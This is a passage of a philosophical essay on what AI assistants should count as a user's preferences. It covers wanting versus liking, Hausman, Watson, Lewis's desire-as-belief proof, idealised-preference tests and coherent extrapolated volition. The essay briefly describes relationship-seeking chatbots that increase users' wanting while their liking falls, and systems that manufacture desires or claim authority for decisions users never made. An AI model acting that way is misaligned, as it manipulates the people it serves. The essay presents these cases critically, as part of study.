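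These experiments show that an urge is not always a sign of benefit. Urges are still some evidence, because wanting and liking usually go together. Robinson and Berridge think that people want things they do not like at all only in a few extreme cases, if ever, and they stress that many addicts still enjoy their drugs. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more while their liking for it stayed high and stable, so their growing urges were a poor guide to how much they enjoyed drinking.

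Heathwood thinks that if you are genuinely attracted to something and believe you have it, you take pleasure in it. The rats' flinching suggests that they took no pleasure in the shocks, so he could say that they were merely disposed to touch the shock rod. It is less clear what he should say about a long-term addict who feels an intense craving but expects little enjoyment from satisfying it, because he counts urges as attractions but also says that attractions involve enthusiasm. If the craving counts as an attraction, then on his view satisfying it benefits the addict even without the enjoyment. If it doesn't, an assistant has to find out both how strongly its user feels pulled towards something and whether they would enjoy it.

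### Wanting and liking an AI companion

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials that measured something like this split in about 2,000 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity, and assigned participants to them at random. The versions ranged in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, as a measure of liking. As a measure of wanting, they reported each week how sad they felt that their conversations were over.

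In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. Sadness at parting rose over the same period, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. By the end, 23% of participants had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking chatbots had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

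The measure of wanting is the weakest part of the study. Sadness that something has ended is not the same as an urge to go back to it, and the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The 23% figure depends on the direction of two trends in each person's answers, so some people will be in this group by chance. The randomised comparison is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person falls into the group for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a colder one. This is a small effect for a single month, but hundreds of millions of people use AI companions.

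People who seek out relationships with AI companions may get more from them. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, followed 16 young adults with AI romantic partners through diaries and interviews. Participants reported better well-being and new social skills, but they also said the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit. The study had no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the relationships caused the improvement. But the participants' accounts show that someone can both value a companion and feel trapped by it. An objective that measured only how strongly people felt drawn to a companion would not distinguish between the two.

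### What the desire account gets right

Despite these problems, felt desire seems to matter in a way that mere dispositions do not. Many philosophers accept a resonance condition, on which nothing can be good for a person who is indifferent to it. Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes, called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, treats the condition as one of the main reasons to hold a desire theory. Heathwood points out that the condition favours attractions over dispositions, since a person can be disposed to bring something about and still be indifferent to it.

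Heathwood's test is a being that has goals but finds nothing appealing. It plays chess like the computer Deep Blue, always trying to win but never enjoying victory or minding defeat. It is hard to see what such a being gains by winning. Heathwood suspects that people who at first think it does benefit are picturing someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who seems detached but does care about things. If an objective is built on attraction, we can explain why satisfying people's preferences should matter to them, whereas an objective built on dispositions would serve this being and a delighted child equally well.

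The desire account also covers creatures that make few explicit judgements. An infant who licks its lips at something sweet and reaches for more plainly wants it, though it has no view about whether sugar is better than milk. A dog waiting at the door likewise wants to go out without such a view. Adults, too, often want things without having asked themselves whether those things are good. A system that looks after a baby or a person with advanced dementia may have little besides signs of desire to guide it.

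But attraction can be missing in people whose well-being still matters. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, objects that people with mild anhedonia, who feel little enthusiasm for anything, still seem to benefit when they get what they are trying to get. An assistant that tracked only attraction would have little to do for them. Mariqueo-Russell also doubts that there are two kinds of desire, because the same desire can lose its appeal and later regain it. This doubt poses little problem for Heathwood, who is willing to say that a single state varies in both motivational force and felt appeal, as long as well-being depends on the appeal.

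Mariqueo-Russell proposes instead that desires need not motivate in proportion to their strength. In one of his examples, a severely depressed man wanted to go to his son's wedding and had electroshock therapy to prepare for it. When the day came he could not get out of bed, and it broke his heart. An assistant could not have inferred from his behaviour that morning how much he wanted to go. The example favours the desire account over the choice account, but it also shows how hard it is to measure the relevant desires.

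### Cravings and manufactured desires

Critics of desire theories have long argued that getting what we want can be bad for us. Heathwood replies that it can be good in itself and still bad overall. If a thirsty person drinks from a polluted river, the relief is good, but the illness that follows frustrates many more desires than the drink satisfied. The desire theory can therefore explain why they should not drink. This is a good answer for cravings that lead to bad effects later, such as a craving to smoke, but it gives no reason to resist a craving that doesn't, like the one for the pizza.

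Critics also object that satisfying a desire does a person no good if marketing created it. Heathwood's example is watching late-night infomercials until he wants nothing more than a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. He replies that a desire is satisfied only if it lasts while the person has the thing, and that people often stop wanting a heavily marketed gadget soon after it arrives. The purchase may also have been bad for him overall if he spent more than he could afford. But if he can afford the vacuum cleaner and is glad to have it, he thinks it did benefit him, and that it would be paternalistic to deny this because marketing created the desire.

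This view is reasonable for one customer and one gadget, but it is dangerous as an instruction to a system that can influence what people want. Suppose a system can either satisfy a desire of intensity 5 that you already have, or create and satisfy one of intensity 8. If it maximises the total intensity of satisfied desires, it should create the new one. By the same rule, it should favour the harmless addiction, provided that the drug appeals to you and the supply never runs out. A developer could exclude desires that the system itself created, but the system would then need to estimate what each user would have wanted without it. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, people who had talked to relationship-seeking chatbots were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, so a system that tracks their desires may be partly tracking its own influence.

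Bruckner proposes a different filter, on which satisfying a desire benefits a person only if they could explain, in terms that others can understand, what they see in its object. The explanation does not have to make anyone else want it. Someone who loves counting blades of grass passes if they say that it soothes them. Someone who watches every sunset out of habit and can find nothing to like about it fails, as would the radio man. A desire created by a skilled marketer could still pass, because the marketer can supply a reason along with it. The filter also excludes infants, who cannot explain what they see in a sweet taste, and so gives up one of the main advantages of the desire account. An adult who can say what is good about an option has already come close to judging that it is good.

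## Is a preference a judgement about what is better?

On the valuation account, Ana prefers sleep even while she keeps watching clips. The best-known account of preferences as evaluations, which Hausman built to fit economics, does not imply this. We need an account on which people can value one thing and pursue another. That raises the question of how judging is connected to wanting, and a short proof from decision theory shows that the connection is less simple than it looks.

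### Hausman's account and its five axioms

In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) distinguishes four uses of "prefer". When he says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food, he means that the dog enjoys the beef more. When Margaret Thatcher expressed a preference between policies, she meant that she judged one better. Racial preferences in hiring favour some applicants, whatever the employer likes or thinks. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer soup or salad is only asking which one she is choosing. Hausman argues that economists mostly use the word as Thatcher did, and that they should.

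More exactly, he thinks that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank options, whereas someone can want coffee without ranking it against anything. They are subjective because they rank options as the person understands them, even if they misunderstand them. They are total because they cover everything the person finds relevant to the choice. For example, Thatcher might have objected to government health care on ideological grounds while seeing political reasons to strengthen the National Health Service. These are partial evaluations, and she would have had to weigh them against each other to reach a total one.

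Hausman arrives at this account by asking what preferences would have to be like for economists' theory of choice to be true of them. He finds five axioms in the theory, though textbooks usually list only the first two:

1. Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
2. Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
3. Context independence: how the person ranks x and y does not vary with the context or with what else is available.
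4. Stability: the person's preferences stay largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
5. Choice determination: people never knowingly pass over an option they prefer, and if they know of an available option that they prefer to all the others, they choose it.

Hausman claims that preferences must be the kind of thing the axioms could be true of, which rules out many accounts of what preferences are. He does not think the axioms define preference, since someone with an incomplete ranking still has preferences.

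Most of the argument depends on the fifth axiom, that preferences determine choices. For this to hold, preferences must be able to move people to act. They must also be total, meaning that they include every consideration that affects a choice. If Jill's preferences left out her moral commitments, and those commitments sometimes changed what she did, her preferences and beliefs would not determine her choices.

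The first three axioms are demanding. Ordinary preferences change with circumstances, as Thoma's preference between coffee and tea does, so a ranking that held in every context would have to cover complete states of the world. Hausman thinks the only plausible way to approximate such a ranking is to weigh many competing considerations, so he describes it as an evaluation rather than a gut feeling.

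A total ranking need not be a careful one. Parts of Jill's may rest on a whim or on ignorance, and she might abandon it if she thought about it for five minutes. A preference in Hausman's sense is therefore not the same as a considered valuation. But it is open to criticism, and Hausman (2011), in *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences*, rejects the view that preferences are matters of taste that nobody can rationally assess. If Jill ranks a job first because she misread the salary, a friend can show her the mistake, whereas nobody can correct a craving in that way.

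### Angner's objection

In *What Preferences Really Are*, the economist and philosopher Erik Angner (2018) disputes both the description and the recommendation. He argues that preferences in economics are not judgements that one thing is better than another all told, and that economists do not need an explicit definition of preference. The leading economists of the post-war decades treated preferences as a starting point and refused to say where they came from. Angner also finds little sign in economists' work that people form preferences by exhaustive comparison, and thinks cognitive science has fairly conclusively refuted that idea. Ben, for example, buys the same bread each week without comparing it with anything, and he would have hardly any preferences if they had to come from exhaustive comparison.

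Hausman replies that this confuses what preferences are with how people form them. Only someone with a complete and transitive ranking of everything would need to have done all that weighing, and nobody has such a ranking. He admits that some of his wording invited the misreading. He accepts that the post-war economists said what Angner reports, but he thinks they were wrong about their own practice, which requires preferences to be subjective states distinct from choices.

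Hausman answers the objection by explaining that his account does not require much thought, because calling preferences evaluations means "only that they are rankings that influence choices". Ben's habit of buying the same bread could meet that standard. Such a ranking may come from a judgement about what is better, but it does not have to, so Hausman's account is further from the valuation account than its name suggests.

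### Why Hausman's account has no room for akrasia

Ana knows that she could put the phone down, and she keeps watching. By the fifth axiom, she does not prefer to sleep. If she says she thinks sleep would be better, Hausman has to treat that thought as a partial evaluation. Her total ranking must also include something else, perhaps how funny the clips are, that puts watching ahead.

The philosopher of economics Aki Lehtinen reviews Hausman's book in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* (2013) and points out that nobody can choose against their preferences if preferences already contain everything that moves them. In an example from Amartya Sen, a plane passenger lowers his window shade so that his neighbour can play a silly computer game. Sen thinks the passenger acts against his own preference out of courtesy, while Hausman thinks a passenger who accepts the rules of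 courtesy prefers to lower the shade. Lehtinen finds Hausman's description implausible, because the passenger knows what his options were and the description convinces only those who already think that preferences are total.

According to Lehtinen, Hausman grants that his account does not let economists discuss akrasia, which is intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better. He thinks economists can accept this limitation, since they mostly study the combined effects of many people's choices. That is reasonable for a study of the bread market, but an assistant in Ana's bedroom must deal with one person's lapse. Hausman allows that a total ranking may fail to determine a choice when there is a "blunder in execution", which would cover someone who taps the wrong icon. If the exception also covered watching two hours of clips, the fifth axiom would rule out very little.

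This makes Hausman's account less different from the choice account, for a preference-satisfaction objective, than it first appears. The two differ when a person has false beliefs, like Tony at the pizzeria, or cares about things they do not get to choose. When someone knows what the options are and picks one, both accounts imply that they did not prefer any of the others.

### Valuing and merely desiring

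The philosopher Gary Watson wanted to explain how someone can act intentionally but not freely, as when a kleptomaniac steals. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) answers that "what a person most wants" can mean either what they desire most strongly or what they value most, and that what they value most does not always move them.

Watson's clearest example is a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He wants to do this even though he sees nothing good in it, not even a small good outweighed by the opponent's injuries. More often, people see some value in what they desire but desire it more strongly than that value warrants.

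We can tell these two cases apart by asking whether the person would lose anything by holding back. Watson compares a man who decides on celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him with a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The first man gives up something he values for something he values more, while the second thinks he gives up nothing. If Ana enjoys the clips and counts that in their favour, she is like the first man, and she loses something she values when an assistant stops the clips, even if stopping is better overall.

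Whether a want is a valuing depends on where it comes from, not what it is for. A person can want to eat because they are hungry, because eating is pleasant and because they think they should be well nourished. Only some of these sources depend on a judgement about what is good; hunger, for example, would persist whatever the person thought about food.

Judgement and appetite need not conflict. We value a good dinner partly because we get hungry, and most of us would think we had lost something if tasteless capsules fed us and permanently ended our hunger. An objective that tracks valuations would often have to satisfy appetites, because people judge it good to have and indulge them.

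A person's conscience can also differ from their values. Watson describes someone whose upbringing makes them averse to divorce even though they see no justification for staying married. They may feel guilty, and may even say that divorce is wicked, but the aversion comes from habit and not from a judgement about what to do. Ana's "I really should stop" could also come from habit, so an assistant cannot identify a valuation just by looking for words such as "should".

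Another way to identify what people really want is to ask which of their desires they want to act on, roughly as Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971. On that approach, Ana's real preference is for sleep because she wants to act on her desire for sleep. Watson objects that a desire about desires is only one more desire, and adding it to the conflict doesn't explain why it, rather than the others, represents what the person really wants. People also usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which desire they should act on. Their answer then gives them a reason to want to act on one desire over another.

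Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that they would say, in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that it is something of a fiction to suppose most people have worked out such a view, though nearly everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend. The moment has to be cool because a desire can temporarily affect what someone thinks. A person with a strong craving may sincerely say that its object is worth having, even though they would have disagreed an hour earlier and will disagree an hour later. How cool and well informed the person has to be is a question about considered valuation.

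Watson defines a person's valuational system as whatever combines with their factual beliefs to produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. Their motivational system is whatever actually moves them. Akrasia is possible because the two systems can differ, but Watson holds that they cannot differ completely. If a person were never inclined to act on a value, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that they did not hold it. If Ana had never once put the phone down early, set an alarm or regretted a late night, we would have reason to doubt that she judged sleep better. Her behaviour is therefore evidence of her judgement, though no single choice is conclusive.

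Watson also thinks that animals, as we normally understand them, have appetites but no valuational system. If so, a dog waiting at the door has a preference on the desire account but not on the valuation account.

### Can a preference be a belief?

If preferring sleep is judging it better, and judging it better is believing it is better, then a preference is a belief. Followers of David Hume resist this conclusion because they hold that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire.

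Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, opens with a case against Hume. Your department has to hire either Neiss, an affable old friend, or Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. A belief seems to have overridden your desires. Lewis, who sides with Hume, answers that some desires are warm and others cold. Your desire for Neiss is warm because you enjoy the thought of having him as a colleague. Your desire for the best candidate is cold, but it can still move you. Cold desires resemble what Heathwood calls wanting in the behavioural sense.

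Hume's opponent can accept this and say that the cold desire is the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis formalized that suggestion in decision theory and showed that it leads to a contradiction.

Write C(A) for a person's credence in A, meaning how confident they are that A is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write A° for the proposition that A is good. The strength of the person's desire for A is V(A), the average value of the situations in which A is true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true:

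V(A) = Σ C(w | A) × u(w)

Here each w is a complete possible situation, and u(w) is how much the person values it. The desire-as-belief thesis is that V(A) = C(A°) for every A and in every rational state of mind, with V scaled from 0 to 1.

Suppose the person learns that A is true. V(A) does not change, because it was already an average over situations in which A is true. But the thesis has to hold both before and after the person learns this, so V(A) must equal both the old credence in A°, C(A°), and the new one, C(A° | A). Then C(A° | A) = C(A°), which means that A and "A is good" must be probabilistically independent. This must be so for every rational person at every time, but it is easy to find evidence that would make the two dependent.

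Suppose Ana's sister may move to Ana's town. Ana thinks it 50% likely that her sister will come and 50% likely that her coming would be good, and she treats the two claims as independent. A friend who knows both sisters then tells Ana only that at least one of these claims is true.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| She comes, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She comes, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
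| She does not come, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not come, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Ana's credence that her sister's coming would be good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, because it would be good in two of the three remaining possibilities. But conditional on her sister coming, it is still 1/2, so whether her coming would be good is no longer independent of whether she comes.

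The friend's news ruled out only a possibility in which the sister stays away, so Ana learns nothing from it about how things would go if her sister came. Her desire for her sister to come should therefore stay at 1/2, but the thesis implies that it should rise to 2/3. The two values differ because Ana's credence that the move would be good also covers possibilities in which her sister never moves, while the strength of her desire depends only on those in which she does.

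This short proof comes from Lewis's 1996 sequel. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the 1988 original used a more general updating rule, which also covers evidence that leaves a person unsure. They add that requiring desire and credence to be only nearly equal or proportional does not help, because the gap between them can be large. Williams (2010) notes in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that the result extends to goodness that comes in degrees. The short proof does need each of the four possibilities to have some probability at the start, but a thesis that held only when one of them was impossible would not be worth much.

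### What the replies give up

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, gives up the equation and proposes that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness, not to the extent that they are confident it is good. This is more plausible even apart from the proof. Suppose Ana is certain that a quiet evening would be mildly good, worth 2 units, and thinks a party has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units and a 40% chance of being worth nothing. She is more confident that the quiet evening would be good, but the party's expected goodness is 6 units, so if she cares about how good things are, she should want to go to the party.

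Broome's version also handles the case of the sister. If we average the goodness of her coming over the possibilities in which she comes, the friend's news doesn't change that average, and it doesn't change Ana's desire either. Williams points out one limitation, which is that the judgements that drive desire are now about complete outcomes. We might have hoped that simply believing it good to give this money to charity could motivate someone to give it. Nissan-Rozen's later paper, *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (2015), proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

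Hájek and Pettit keep the equation but drop the assumption that "A is good" always expresses the same proposition. On some theories of ethics, calling something good reports the speaker's own approval, so the proposition expressed depends on the speaker's state of mind. When the friend's news changes Ana's credences, it may also change what she would mean by "good", and the new proposition need not have a probability of 2/3. Lewis thought this too easy, since there is nearly always some proposition with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that established theories give a principled way to choose the proposition. For example, many consequentialists think the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own credences, which vary from person to person.

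This reply is awkward for the valuation account. If "sleep would be better" means only that Ana approves of sleep more, her approval cannot be a feeling that shifts towards the clip whenever the clip attracts her, because then she could not judge sleep better while craving the clip.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, look instead at what people can learn. They split each possible world into two parts, one containing all the facts and the other settling what is good. If a person's credences about the two parts are independent and the person learns only facts, learning A never changes their credence that A is good, so the contradiction does not arise. The friend's odd message creates a correlation because it mixes the two parts. This reply works only if we restrict the thesis to purely factual propositions and assume that facts and values are never correlated in anyone's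 mind.

Whether something happens is often correlated with how good it would be. If Ana's sister would come only if she expected them to get on, her coming is evidence that it will be good. Bradley and List say that in such cases we should instead drop the assumption that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. They imagine an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres, and who would like athletic merit to depend mainly on jumping. On learning that she will sprint well, she might hope that it depends mainly on sprinting. But dropping this assumption does not save the simple thesis. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire Expectation Invariance*, refute every version with only two levels of goodness without using the assumption. They also show that theses linking desire to expected goodness are consistent with decision theory if, as Hájek and Pettit suggested,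 the contents of value propositions are not fixed.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest changing the decision theory so that it measures desire by what A would bring about rather than what A is evidence for. Learning A can then change how desirable A is, which blocks the first step of the proof. Williams shows that the problem returns in several versions of this approach, for instance for people who know the objective chances. Williams thinks the weak point is the assumption that a rational person could learn any proposition and nothing more, including "A or A is good".

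### Judgement without the equation

The valuation account does not need the simple equation Lewis attacked, which sets the strength of a desire equal to a degree of confidence. On the valuation account, to prefer sleep to the clip is to judge sleep better, which is a comparison. A defender of the account can hold that preferences are evaluative beliefs and deny that such beliefs always move people to the same degree. This means giving up Hausman's fifth axiom, but anyone who believes in akrasia has to do that anyway.

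Judgements can still guide what people do. Because Ana thinks sleep would be better, she may charge her phone in the kitchen or ask the assistant at lunchtime to close the app at eleven that night. These actions show the link between valuing and motivation that Watson requires, even if she still watches the clips on most nights. She can also report her judgement while feeling no urge to act on it, much as the department member can explain the vote for Meane without any enthusiasm for him. Her report may be insincere or mistaken, but her lack of enthusiasm does not make it false.

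An assistant with this target would need to estimate separately how good Ana judges each option to be and how strongly it moves her. It would also have to compare how good she judges the options to be. If it asked only whether each option was good, and picked the one she was surest about, it would keep her at home on the night of the party.

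## What makes a valuation considered, and is relying on it paternalistic?

Watson's standard of a cool moment doesn't specify how calm and well informed Ana must be for her judgement to count as considered. Philosophers and economists have proposed more exact tests, but these can give different results for the same night. Several of these tests also depend on what Ana would think rather than what she has thought, so a system could claim her authority for decisions she never made.

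### Five tests

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those shown in the person's behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Harsanyi wanted to accept that people can want things that are bad for them, while keeping the principle that what is good for a person ultimately depends only on their own wants. He considers a want irrational when it conflicts with what the person prefers at a deeper level.

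When Harsanyi adds up preferences across people, he also excludes sadism, envy and malice, even where they are someone's true preferences. This filter depends on what we owe to others, not on what the person would think after reflection, so a thoughtful sadist's preferences could pass every test in this section and still be excluded.

The philosopher Richard Brandt considered a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example in which a Harvard professor considering a post in Los Angeles is supposed to ask whether he would prefer it after this treatment.

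Peter Railton's version, from a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), adds a second step. Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, and calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want the ordinary A to want. The second step matters because A and A+ have different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. They would benefit from looking up the session times, but their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look.

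Frankfurt's test is which desire a person wants to act on, so it doesn't require imagining a better-informed version of that person. Not every desire about a desire passes. A therapist might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand it, without wanting to act on it. An unwilling addict's desire does pass, because he has the craving but wants a different desire to determine what he does.

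Derek Parfit called preferences about a whole life, or a large part of one, global preferences. He imagined choosing between fifty excellent years and an endless life barely worth living. If we add up satisfied desires, the endless life eventually has the higher total, yet most people would prefer the fifty years. As Heathwood puts it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction.

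Most of these writers were asking about desires or about what is good for a person. A proponent of the valuation account can adapt their tests by asking what Ana would judge better under the same conditions.

### One midnight, five tests

Suppose Ana hasn't read an email cancelling her first meeting, so she doesn't know she can sleep until eight. She knows she feels flat after an hour of clips, but she rarely thinks about it. If she pictured that feeling vividly a few times, the clips would lose their appeal. If she stopped now, she would lie awake worrying, but one more clip would settle her. She would rather have a few late nights a month than none, but this is her ninth in a row.

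| Test | What it asks | Answer for tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | What would she prefer if she knew the facts and reasoned carefully? | Watch for another half hour |
| Brandt | Which desires would survive vivid, repeated attention to the facts? | Stop, because the desire for clips would not survive |
| Railton | What would a fully informed Ana want her to want? | One more clip, then sleep |
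| Frankfurt | Which desire does she want to act on? | Stop |
| Parfit | Which pattern of life does she prefer? | Stop, though in a quieter month she could carry on |

The answers would change if the details were filled in differently. Harsanyi's test, for instance, would give the same answer as Brandt's if "the state of mind most conducive to rational choice" included picturing the facts vividly, which his definition leaves open. Even the tests that give the same answer tonight would respond differently to new information. Reading the email might change which desire Ana wants to act on, but it would not make the clips appealing again to someone who had been through Brandt's treatment.

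Frankfurt's test has the advantage of using only attitudes Ana already has, but it still faces Watson's objection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar objection in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), using the case of Harriet, who feels a sadistic wish for her co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. Watson could say her second wish deserves priority because it expresses a judgement. That fits Harriet's case, but a man whose parents taught him to be ashamed of dancing may wish he had no desire to dance, even though he sees nothing wrong with it. His second-order desire is left over from his upbringing, and a system should not give it priority over his desire to dance.

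### Has she said so, or would she?

Ana actually endorses going to bed if she has thought about it and says that this is what she wants. She hypothetically endorses it if she would say so if she were informed. Frankfurt's test requires something close to actual endorsement, while Harsanyi's, Brandt's and Railton's require the hypothetical kind. Parfit's can use either, since some people have thought about the shape of their lives and many haven't.

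An assistant can check actual endorsement by asking, but Ana's answer will reflect her mistakes. She hasn't read the email, so she says she must sleep. Hypothetical endorsement, or what she would endorse if she knew the facts, corrects the mistake, but only the assistant claims to know what she would endorse. When a single fact is missing, the assistant can show her the email and ask again, but it can't show her everything that might change her answer.

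It is also puzzling why anyone who makes a person's own attitudes the standard should want to correct them. The philosopher David Enoch compares this to checking a watch's battery, which we do because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, a flat battery would be no fault. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. In a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, we would cleanse their palate between flavours so that they react to the ice cream and not to their toothpaste. We could do this without believing that any flavour is the correct one to prefer.

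This seems right, and it justifies correcting Ana's beliefs about her options. It is a weaker reason for giving her more empathy, or for consulting her when she is calm rather than excited. Carlsmith points out that most idealising procedures make changes of this second kind, and that we cannot tell from the facts alone which of these changes are improvements.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

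The most ambitious hypothetical test comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes what a superintelligent AI should do. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and says his volition is for box B. The AI would extrapolate the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had "grown up farther together".

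Yudkowsky's account depends heavily on people's wish to be better. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others, when in fact Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This conclusion relies on both better information and something like Frankfurt's second-order desires.

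Yudkowsky also describes ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. It has "spread" when the outcome is unpredictable, and "muddle" when the person would complain whatever they got. Its "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept "box B" at once, but he might be unable to understand some distant conclusions. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our far-future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but perhaps it should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the end of the essay, Yudkowsky was unsure whether such rules belonged in the initial design. He meant the procedure only as a starting point, which could replace itself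 with something people wanted more, or shut down if they wanted that.

The essay does not say how to carry out the extrapolation, which it calls "something complicated". A comment under the post by crazy88 and a co-author describes the simplest version. The AI models how a person decides, separates their values from their beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, would then get water. Separating values from beliefs is difficult because, as Carlsmith notes, humans don't store their values separately from their beliefs, habits and moods. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description by Yudkowsky and other editors, recommends the target only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

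### Can one mind hold all the facts?

David Sobel defended the reason for idealising in 2009, but his earlier paper *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) calls the most popular form of idealising unworkable. As crazy88 and the post's co-author set out the argument, some lives can only be judged by living them, and living one can spoil a person's capacity to judge another. Suppose Ana has to compare life as a touring musician with life as a village doctor. To compare them fairly, she would have to live the first, forget it, live the second, and then get all her memories back. But suddenly remembering a life from the outside is very different from living it, and someone who went through this for thousands of lives might go mad. Her verdict might also depend on when we asked her, and we would have no way to know which moment to trust.

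Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that an adviser of this kind is coherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains the argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that no settled personality remained to prefer one of them. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that this adviser is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible.

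As a repair, Norlin also suggests asking what a person would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) raises a worry about limits like this. According to gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, Loeb argued that if we count only the science of a person's own day, what is good for them depends implausibly on when they live. A smoker in 1930 might have endorsed the habit after reading everything then in print.

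Gwern replies to Sobel that the argument works only if the informed judge must never make a mistake, a standard no way of judging lives could meet. The post by crazy88 adds that a philosopher who defines a person's good as whatever their informed self would advise needs that definition to be right in every case, while an AI that consults a model of the informed self only needs a good estimate. The post suggests simulating many versions of the person that develop along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain. This way no single mind has to hold everything, though no version will have lived all the lives it votes on.

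These replies are good enough for most of what an assistant does. Ana's choice tonight depends on an email and a few facts about sleep, which she can easily take in. The replies are less convincing for choices that would change what sort of person she is.

### Would the informed self still be Ana?

Carlsmith imagines meeting a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors, and admits that it cannot explain the appeal. It says he would be making a terrible mistake if he chose a field of happy puppies instead. It might be right, or it might have become alien to Carlsmith even though it started out as him.

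The problem also arises on a smaller scale. Heathwood quotes James Griffin's remark that giving him caviar now would be no favour, even if he would love it after training his palate. Railton's second step deals with this, because an informed Griffin might not want the actual Griffin to have caviar. But the informed self might also despise the ignorant one and wish them ill. If we stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the ignorant one, our definition of a person's good becomes circular.

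Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks why advice like this should matter to the person who receives it. David is miserable in a foreign city. An informed version of him, who loves music, would want him to go to a festival near his flat. If the actual David feels nothing for music, it is hard to see why he should care what his informed self wants for him. Rosati raises the same doubt about a person who lacks empathy but whose adviser has a lot of it.

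One answer is to look for a link between the advice and what the person already cares about. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* counts people's ideals about what sort of person to be among their present motives. If David has always meant to learn to love music, the advice connects to something he already cares about. Otherwise, a system has little reason to treat the music lover's verdict as his. Yudkowsky's notion of distance supports the same caution, since a conclusion David would accept as soon as he heard it is much more plausibly his than one he would need ten years to understand.

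### Different routes, different endings

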